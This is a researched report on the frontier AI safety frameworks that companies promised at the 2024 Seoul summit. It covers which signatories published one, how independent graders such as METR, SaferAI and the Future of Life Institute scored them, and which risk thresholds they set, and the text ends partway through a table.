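# What AI Companies Disclosed After Promising to Publish Frontier Safety Frameworks

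## The Seoul promise and which companies kept it

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company explains which severe risks it watches for in its most capable models, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a test goes badly. Typical risks are that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or breaks into critical infrastructure. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Most of the dozen or so frameworks appeared after May 2024, when sixteen companies promised to write one.

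The companies made the promise at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit together, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) on 21 May 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Samsung, IBM, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Zhipu signed even though China did not join the separate declaration that governments signed at Seoul. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them.

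The idea was not new either. Anthropic had published a framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, the month of the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, says the drafters took their inspiration from those three documents. Because three of the sixteen companies had already published frameworks when they promised to, the other thirteen are a better test of whether the promise worked.

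### What the companies promised

The full text has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes and is available as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents.

Outcome 1 covers risk management and contains most of the substance. Companies agreed to assess their models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose those thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close a model is to crossing a threshold. They also agreed to describe how they would find and apply safeguards, and what they would do when a model's risks reached a threshold. The strongest sentence in the text commits them, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy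 a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

Under Outcome 2, accountability, companies promised to keep these commitments and to give named people the responsibility and resources for doing so. Under Outcome 3, transparency, they promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where publishing information would increase risk, or would reveal business secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

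Those exceptions seem reasonable, since a company shouldn't publish a recipe it used to test for nerve agents. But the company alone decides what is disproportionate, and a reader who finds a gap in a framework can't tell whether the company withheld something or never wrote it. The definitions at the end include a short line that favors disclosure: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The line doesn't specify who should be able to make that assessment.

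Each company was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Companies could change their approach later, provided they did so publicly and gave reasons.

The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. A company whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has nothing to assess yet. That is a fair argument against testing but a weaker one against publishing a framework, because the duty to publish falls on the organisation regardless of which models it has.

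### The parts of a framework

Suppose an invented company, Tarn, worries that a criminal gang with ordinary programming skills could use its next model to shut down a city's water supply. In these documents, such a described path from model to severe harm is called a *threat model*. Tarn's managers decide they will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of such an attack cutting off water to more than 100,000 people. This limit is their *risk tolerance*, the most risk the company says it will accept. Ideally, a risk tolerance includes both a severity and a probability, as Tarn's does.

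Tarn's staff measure a substitute for this probability, because nobody can read it directly off a model. They build a replica of a waterworks network and hire testers about as skilled as the gang. With web search alone, the testers break in on 5% of attempts. The framework calls for stronger protection or a halt when a model reaches a level of ability called the *capability threshold*, which the staff set at a 40% success rate for testers working with the model. The improvement over the 5% baseline is the model's *uplift*.

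Tarn then evaluates the model, as it does before every release and whenever a training run uses four times the computing power of the last model tested. An *evaluation trigger* is an event, date or amount of computing power that obliges a company to test. The testers use a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests, connect it to hacking tools and spend three weeks refining their prompts, because a dangerous model can look harmless if testers put in too little effort. *Elicitation* is this effort to bring out the most a model can do. With it, the testers break in on 50% of attempts, which puts the model over the threshold.

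Tarn must now add *safeguards*, measures that limit harm. It secures the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run anywhere) and adds a filter that blocks help with attacks. The testers then try again. If their success rate falls to 6%, the responsible executive approves the release, and Tarn reports the results and safeguards in a *system card*, the document published with a model. If their success rate is still 45%, Tarn has met its *halting condition*, a circumstance in which it has said it will stop deploying or developing the model.

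The threat model, capability threshold, evaluation, safeguard and decision each depend on the step before, so if one is missing, the later ones don't work. Without the 40% figure, a test result of 50% has no consequence. A company can also include every step but weaken its commitments. It can use *discretionary wording*, writing that it "may" add safeguards or will do so "as appropriate", which leaves it free not to. Or it can add a *competitor clause*, which lets it judge its risk against rivals' releases or relax its safeguards because of them.

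A promise is *checkable* if an outsider can tell whether the company kept it. An outsider who reads "50%" in Tarn's system card and finds the model on sale with no filter knows Tarn broke its promise. If Tarn had promised only "appropriate safeguards" in case of "significant uplift", the same facts would prove very little.

### Who published

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit deadline, an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) increased the number of signatories from sixteen to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

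METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is the usual source for which companies have published frameworks. The 9 December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, all signatories. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that the figure was also twelve in May 2025, so the list did not grow in the next seven months. Most companies either published in time for the Paris summit or did not publish at all.

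The table below shows when each company first published its framework and, where the company has issued dated revisions, which version was in force at the end of 2025. The revision dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a regular scorecard by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The last column shows how many of nine common elements METR found in each document.

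| Signatory | Signed | Framework and dates | Elements found by METR, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023; version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | 9 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework, December 2023; version 2, 15 April 2025 | 9 |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024; version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | 9 |
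| Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025; version 1.1, 14 July 2025 | 9 |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | 9 |
| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, February 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | 8 |
| Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy, 2024 | 7 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework, draft February 2025; finished text 20 August 2025 | 6 |
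| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework, 2024 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, by March 2025 | 5 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 | 4 |
| IBM | May 2024 | Similar document, outside the twelve | not compared |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | Similar document, outside the twelve | not compared |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None | – |
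| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None | – |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | – |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | – |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | – |

Published counts of the companies that broke the promise differ because of IBM and Samsung. METR mentions the two in a footnote as companies that published "similar documents" in response to Seoul, but doesn't analyse what they wrote. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment, made up of IBM, Samsung and the six that published nothing. The same paper points out that the failure wasn't limited to the three Chinese signatories, none of which published. Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi also published nothing, though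 G42, another Abu Dhabi company, did publish.

The bibliography of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists an Inflection page titled "Our policy on frontier safety", but METR does not include the company among the twelve. The title alone is weak evidence of whether the page qualifies as a framework, and any such count depends on someone's judgement of what qualifies.

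The laggards show little sign of having caught up since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai still had no published framework, and its first recommendation for Mistral is to publish a full one. The *MiniMax Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a 2025 catalogue, records no safety framework for MiniMax either. Meanwhile, several of the twelve have issued new versions of their frameworks, partly because American and European law now requires large developers to publish them.

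The companies that published frameworks have also kept signing safety pledges. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point safety plan with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). All six are among the twelve companies METR lists as having published frameworks. In December, several of the companies that published signed ten principles drafted in Britain (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The companies that ignored the Seoul promise have not joined the new pledges.

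### What counts as keeping the promise

If publishing a framework is enough to keep the promise, twelve of the twenty signatories kept it, or fourteen counting IBM and Samsung. This standard has some merit because publication is the only part of the commitments with a deadline, the science of testing was young, and even a poor document gives outsiders a text to hold the company to.

The companies undertook to follow the eight paragraphs and to publish a framework to "demonstrate how they have achieved this". A framework with no threshold can't demonstrate that the company set one. The Midas Project, a watchdog that graded the documents around the time of the Paris summit, took this stricter view. Its findings appeared in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The watchdog credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing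 the dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons, but its director still thought it was time "for each of the signatories to follow through".

METR's comparison makes it possible to see how fast the count falls once content matters.

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
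| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation during testing | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| Policy for updates | 12 | – |

Every company included the elements that are easiest to promise, namely some safeguards, some accountability and an intention to revise the framework. The gaps are in the elements that would require a company to state when it would stop developing or deploying a model.

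Counting each element separately also makes the group look better than it is, because different companies lack different elements. Nine frameworks have capability thresholds and nine have conditions for halting deployment, but only eight have both, since Magic has just the thresholds and Naver just the halting condition. Six of those eight also have conditions for halting development, which the Seoul wording ("develop or deploy") seems to call for: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. These six have all nine elements. Amazon falls short on one point, because it promises not to deploy a model that it can't make safe enough but doesn't promise to stop developing it.

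The count of six could be too high or too low. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting. METR looked specifically for capability thresholds, so a company that used another kind could meet the Seoul commitment and still be recorded as having a gap. A generous reader might also credit Magic with a condition for halting deployment, since Magic says it will require safeguards before wide release if its tests find dangerous capabilities.

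The bigger worry is that METR's table is too lenient, because it records whether an element is present, and a sentence can be enough for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies in far more detail and concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept".

Four companies show where the line gets blurry.

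Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells models to businesses, published on time and at length. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation material, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR notes that it concentrates on risks to Cohere's enterprise customers. These harms are real but mostly not what the signatories meant by severe risks. The document describes how a careful software supplier works, but it has no capability threshold, halting condition or testing schedule. It fulfils the Seoul promise least well of the twelve, and it is hard to see why it should count when IBM's and Samsung's documents appear in a footnote.

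NVIDIA comes closer. Its list of possible risks includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, alongside unlawful discrimination at scale. METR credits NVIDIA with a condition for halting development, based on a passage about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". But the document has no capability threshold to determine when a pause is necessary, so NVIDIA could train any model without contradicting that passage.

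Naver, the South Korean internet company, schedules tests for loss of control every three months, or sooner if a system's performance has grown sixfold. That is more exact than what several larger companies offer, but Naver doesn't say what result would count as too dangerous. Its condition for halting deployment begins with the words "In theory" and covers special-purpose systems that, under certain circumstances, "should not be deployed". If Naver published its quarterly tests, an outsider could check whether it had run them, but couldn't tell what the company was committed to doing afterwards.

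xAI raises a question of timing. What Elon Musk's company published in February 2025 was a draft, and the finished framework followed on 20 August, more than six months after the deadline. METR already covered xAI in its March 2025 edition, so the draft earned the company its place among the publishers. That seems too lenient. A draft tells readers what a company is thinking of promising, and the company can depart from it without breaking anything. On a strict reading xAI missed the deadline and delivered late.

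Even the finished text is a doubtful case. METR lists xAI as having conditions for halting deployment, citing two numerical criteria, one of them an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions. Numbers like these are rare in the frameworks and welcome. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that the August framework does not explicitly define how xAI decides to deploy. It quotes xAI's argument that the expected benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". This makes the criteria weak halting conditions, because xAI could fail to meet one and still deploy.

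Of the available counts, six fits the Seoul text best, because it includes only companies whose frameworks do the two things explicitly promised there: set a risk threshold and commit to stopping if they can't keep risk below it. That count reflects the frameworks as of December 2025. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, four of the six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on competitors. The other two, Microsoft and G42, were not among the nine companies it graded.

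## How specific the frameworks are, according to independent graders

A framework can have a capability threshold, a halting condition and a testing schedule and still leave the company free to do nearly anything. METR recorded only whether each element was present, while other graders have tried to judge how specific the elements are.

The graders come closest to judging specificity. A text is specific to the extent that it rules out things the company could otherwise do. One way to judge this is to imagine a bad test result, list the company's options and cross out those that would break its promises. Suppose an invented company, Tarn, finds that its new model helps testers break into a waterworks. Tarn could release the model as it is, release it with a filter, delay it or abandon it. If Tarn promised only to consider appropriate safeguards, all four options remain open. But if it promised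 not to release the model until a filter brings the testers' success rate below 10%, it can't release the model as it is or with a filter that misses that target.

A framework's specificity is separate from its length, strictness and quality. One line with a number can constrain a company more than ten pages about its values. If Tarn raised its threshold from a 40% success rate to 95%, the text would be just as specific but far more lax. A promise never to accept unreasonable risk sounds strict but rules out nothing until somebody defines "unreasonable". A specific rule can also be a bad one, for example if Tarn carefully measures break-ins at waterworks when the likelier target is a hospital.

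### SaferAI's marks for the twelve frameworks

The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Stelling and colleagues there scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and whether it has worked out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it turns that into thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and how the company monitors whether they still work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can object and who checks.

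SaferAI gives each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A zero means the company never mentions the matter, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% that nobody could reasonably ask for more. The steps are smaller at the bottom because SaferAI wanted to separate silence from a passing mention. The marks roughly measure specificity because a company that writes "we may consider" gets a lower mark than one that writes "we will".

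These scores are only a rough measure of specificity because they also depend on coverage. A company that doesn't mention whistleblowers gets a zero on that criterion, however exact it is about everything else. A company can also be clear and still score badly. Cohere explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considers research on such dangers methodologically immature. SaferAI still gave it 10% for justifying its exclusions, because the criterion requires support from scientific literature, published threat modelling or named outside experts.

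The overall scores also depend on how the criteria are weighted. Covering the main known risks counts for 5% of the total, over three times its share if all 65 criteria counted equally. Google DeepMind got 75% on this criterion because it is the only company that covers all four areas on SaferAI's list (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research). Cohere got 10%. This difference accounts for about three of the twelve points between the two companies' overall scores.

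Grading twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 marks. One researcher gave the first marks in three dimensions and another gave those in governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks to check that the reasoning was sound and that similar passages had received similar marks. SaferAI published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for the marks, writing over 100,000 words about frameworks that total little more than 100 pages.

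The researchers looked only at frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, had also drawn on system cards and research papers. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains that earlier system, which graded companies out of five. No company came close to the "strong" band above four. SaferAI dropped the other sources because a paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated, whereas a framework is a promise about what the company will keep doing. Counting those sources had also favored big companies, which publish more.

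| Company | Version scored | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 2025 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
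| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 2024 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 2024 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | – | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

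Anthropic and OpenAI score well above the other companies, but even they get about a third of the available marks. No company reaches 50% in any dimension. The six companies whose frameworks have all nine of METR's elements also hold the top six places here, though Amazon ties with Microsoft for sixth place. The two methods therefore rank the companies fairly similarly, but a framework with all nine elements can still score 18% when graded on how specific each element is.

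Individual frameworks are also uneven, and those from xAI and Meta describe threats more specifically than safeguards. xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five concrete steps, which SaferAI calls the industry's leading example of a published risk model. But the same framework has the lowest score of all for risk treatment, 5%, partly because its only statement on protecting model weights is that xAI has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Meta scores highest on modelling how harm could occur (41%), with a threat scenario for each outcome it wants to prevent, but gets 10% for its description of security measures.

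The twelve companies have written down how they will watch for dangers they already know about, but all of them score poorly on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. Nine score zero, and the other three score no more than 10%.

Anthropic's 34% is a grade for an earlier version of its policy. Anthropic (2026) replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, after SaferAI had closed its assessment. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, version 2.2 kept the central elements of the original policy, which paired levels of capability with the protections each would require. Version 3.0 changed the policy substantially. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but Anthropic's marks in the twelve-company study are still those for version 2.2.

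### The peer ceiling

To test whether marks this low mean that SaferAI is asking for the impossible, the researchers calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it copied whichever of the twelve did best. They call this score the *peer ceiling*.

SaferAI's criteria include whether a company has a management committee dedicated to risk and whether it has an executive risk officer. G42 describes such a committee in detail but only mentions roles that resemble an executive risk officer. Anthropic describes such an officer but has no management committee dedicated to risk.

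| Criterion | Anthropic | G42 | Higher mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management risk committee | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Average, with equal weights | 37.5% | 57.5% | 82.5% |

A company that adopted G42's committee and Anthropic's officer would score 82.5%, far more than either company, using only practices that already exist. SaferAI combined the best practices of all twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria, using its own weights, and got 54%, which is three times the median and 20 points above the highest-scoring real framework.

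The ceiling is 75% for governance, 54% for treatment, 47% for identification and 39% for analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that most AI companies haven't copied governance practices that already exist elsewhere, such as the risk committees that banks and airlines have had for decades. For analysis, there may be no good practice to copy yet, because nobody knows how to calculate the yearly probability that a model causes a catastrophe. This seems right, and it means that a low mark for governance reflects worse on a company than an equally low mark for analysis.

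The 54% is biased upward because it uses the highest of twelve marks on each criterion. When a reviewer was too generous to the leading company, the error raised the figure, while errors in the other direction mostly dropped out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Perhaps the leaders could learn from these companies, or perhaps, as the researchers also suggest, it is easy for a company to write an ambitious document when its models are too weak for anyone to make the company act on it.

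Still, the peer ceiling serves its purpose, because a company can't easily claim that a commitment is too hard to put on paper when a competitor has already done so.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The other main scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, is broader and gives letter grades. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and asked seven reviewers to grade them. Most of the reviewers are professors of machine learning or AI governance, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The index has 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is published safety frameworks. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew about and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades.

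This is the fourth and latest edition of the index. The table shows its framework grades beside those from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Published framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| xAI | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
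| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead again, but this is weaker confirmation of SaferAI's result than it looks, because the institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, whose staff also supplied the evidence for them. Only the grading was separate. The two sets of graders reached similar verdicts from much the same evidence, which shows that the verdicts are reasonable, but both would miss anything that evidence left out.

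Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- even though, over the same months, the company gave up its unilateral promise to pause, which many readers cared about most. The reviewers knew about the change, and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments". The institute also praises Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework and for committing to outside audits, so the reviewers may have thought that the gains outweighed the loss. The panel had also gained a new member, which alone could move the average by a notch.

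### Other graders

In 2024, Jide Alaga and two colleagues published GovAI's grading rubric, which has seven criteria, including robustness, and a scale from A to F. They proposed it for others to use and did not grade any companies themselves. Stelling and colleagues object that a heading such as "robustness" doesn't specify what a company must do to earn an A, which is partly why they built their own list of 65 narrower criteria. The Midas Project grades the signatories in its Seoul Tracker.

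AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored seven companies on what they do to prevent extreme risks. Their frameworks are only part of that. In the July 2025 version, Google DeepMind got the highest score for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon, at 26%, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got zero (Stein-Perlman, 2025). The order was quite different for sharing information about risks, with Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 32%, xAI at 28% and Google DeepMind at 13%. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover frameworks issued since.

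### Why the graders disagree

The graders disagree most clearly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta ahead, 21% to 20%. The Future of Life Institute gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%.

Most of the gap on AI Lab Watch comes from Stein-Perlman giving credit for safety research, which Google DeepMind does a lot of, and for system cards. SaferAI deliberately ignores both and grades only the promises, and Meta's are firmer in places. Meta describes how it would notice new kinds of risk after release and build tests for them, whereas Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary". The two scorecards can rank a pair of companies in opposite orders and both be right, because one company can do more for safety than the other while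 promising less.

The difference between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute is harder to explain by scope, since both graded frameworks. Weighting probably explains part of it. Meta leads Google DeepMind in three of SaferAI's dimensions but trails in risk treatment, 20% to 27%. If treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead 21.8% to 21.0%. The institute lets its reviewers choose their own weights, and an expert who cares more about safeguards than about committees could easily choose these. The reviewers also saw seven or eight months of later evidence. Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's table is too small to support any conclusion about which framework is better.

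Z.ai has not published a framework, yet its D- in this category is only one grade below the mark for xAI, which has published one. The Future of Life Institute explains that Z.ai's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Reviewers received a briefing on Chinese law so that they wouldn't mark Chinese companies down merely for working under binding rules instead of publishing voluntary policies. This was sensible, because a company that has to satisfy a regulator may manage some risks without telling the public how.

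But the explanation is incomplete, because DeepSeek operates under the same Chinese laws and got an F. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and has some procedures for responding to incidents, which may have earned it some credit, but Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D- without answering the survey. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so an outsider can't trace where the extra credit came from. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so a reader who thinks a mark is too generous can look up the quotation behind it and dispute the mark.

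A missing framework should score zero for specificity. Z.ai's D- reflects how China regulates AI rather than anything Z.ai has promised.

### Objections to the marks

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in the study that they check whether a company describes a process, and can't tell whether the process is any good. NVIDIA gets 75% for risk culture, the highest score of the twelve companies, because it writes about regular safety drills and about making risk part of its engineers' daily work. SaferAI can't tell whether the drills are useful. A company could also set a capability threshold so high that a model would be dangerous long before reaching it, and still get credit for having one. The researchers say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform, which companies don't publish.

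A company could also be safer than its framework suggests. SaferAI responds that it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low mark means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair judgment of the framework, but it doesn't show that the company itself is unsafe. Low marks are still more informative than high ones, because a low mark shows that the company failed to promise something, while a company with a high mark may not have done what it promised.

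The benchmark is more contestable, because nuclear power and aviation developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents, while AI companies have been writing frameworks only since 2023. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and says it chose them deliberately because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. Its best reply, though a partial one, is the peer ceiling, the score a company would get by copying every best practice from the twelve. That score is 54%, so nearly half of the available marks are for things that none of the twelve has put in writing. Some of these, such as calculating a probability of catastrophe, may not be possible yet. Others require no new science, such as a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, which no company has made.

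The researchers also acknowledge that vague wording can be useful when a framework is mainly meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks, because it lets the company change course, while rigid rules could distort its judgement. The same vagueness is a defect if outsiders are supposed to use the framework to hold the company to account. The researchers conclude that the present frameworks suit learning better than accountability.

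The marks also depend on judgement, and two sensible people can disagree on whether the same paragraph deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI had several researchers review the marks until few disagreements remained, and it published its reasons. An earlier set of marks suggests how much room for disagreement there was. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (July 2025) gives OpenAI 50% for covering the main known risks and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. SaferAI's later study gives OpenAI 75% and 50% under the same two headings, although OpenAI's framework was still version 2.

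A single mark can move by 40 points even when the company's wording stays the same. SaferAI may have changed the checklists behind the headings, though Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that its ratings from that month already had 65 criteria. Or the reviewers may just have read the passage more generously the second time.

The totals look much steadier. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Anthropic 35% and Meta 22% in July 2025, each within a point of its score in the later study. MLex also reports that Meta scored 14% the year before. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because between the two ratings SaferAI stopped counting system cards and papers, and Meta published its first framework. It is reasonable to trust the nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42, ignore gaps of one or two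 points, and check the quotation before relying on the score for any single criterion.

The most awkward objection is that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The study discloses this next to the results, but everyone who reviewed the marks was a SaferAI researcher, so the only real protection is that anyone can check the published reasons. Even without favouritism, an adviser who knows what a good framework should contain will include those things, and the text will then do well on a test that the same organisation designed. G42's lead over Meta comes mostly from governance (38% against 15%), where an adviser can fairly easily add a committee or a reporting channel to the document.

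The problem matters only for G42's own rank. Without G42, the median stays at 18%. The peer ceiling falls by only about 1.5 percentage points, to roughly 52%, because G42 alone has the highest mark on just three criteria. Most of that drop comes from the management risk committee criterion, where the next best company, Meta, gets 25%.

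## The thresholds at which companies call a model too dangerous

Even a company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve companies would score only 39% on SaferAI's rating for risk analysis and evaluation. One reason is that the frameworks often don't distinguish between a capability threshold, a risk tolerance and a benchmark score.

Tarn, the invented company that fears an attack on a waterworks, separates its risk tolerance, capability threshold and benchmark scores. Its risk tolerance is a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster per year, and its capability threshold is a 40% break-in rate among testers using the model. If the model also correctly answers 170 of 200 exam questions about industrial pumps, its benchmark score is 85%. That score is easy to get, but it doesn't show that the model could help someone cut off a city's water. Tarn therefore needs one argument linking the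 score to break-ins and another linking break-ins to the yearly chance of disaster.

OpenAI distinguishes fairly clearly between a test score and a capability threshold. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that the company sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of senior staff then reviews the results and applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework doesn't include the scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests either.

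The companies' texts vary in age. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. For the other ten companies, METR quotes the frameworks in force in December 2025.

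### Which dangers each company covers

In the table, "threshold" means the company describes a level of ability that would worry it. "Provisional" means the company itself calls its level exploratory or illustrative, and "named" means it lists the danger without setting a level. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from their own documents, and the rest come from METR.

| Company and version | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
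|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold | – | Threshold | Threshold | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Provisional | Named |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0, September 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Provisional | Provisional |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – | – |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | – | – |
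| Magic, 2024 | Provisional | Provisional | Provisional | Provisional | – |
| Meta, 1.1, July 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | – | – | – |
| G42, February 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | – | – | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | Benchmark limit | Named | – | Benchmark limit | – |
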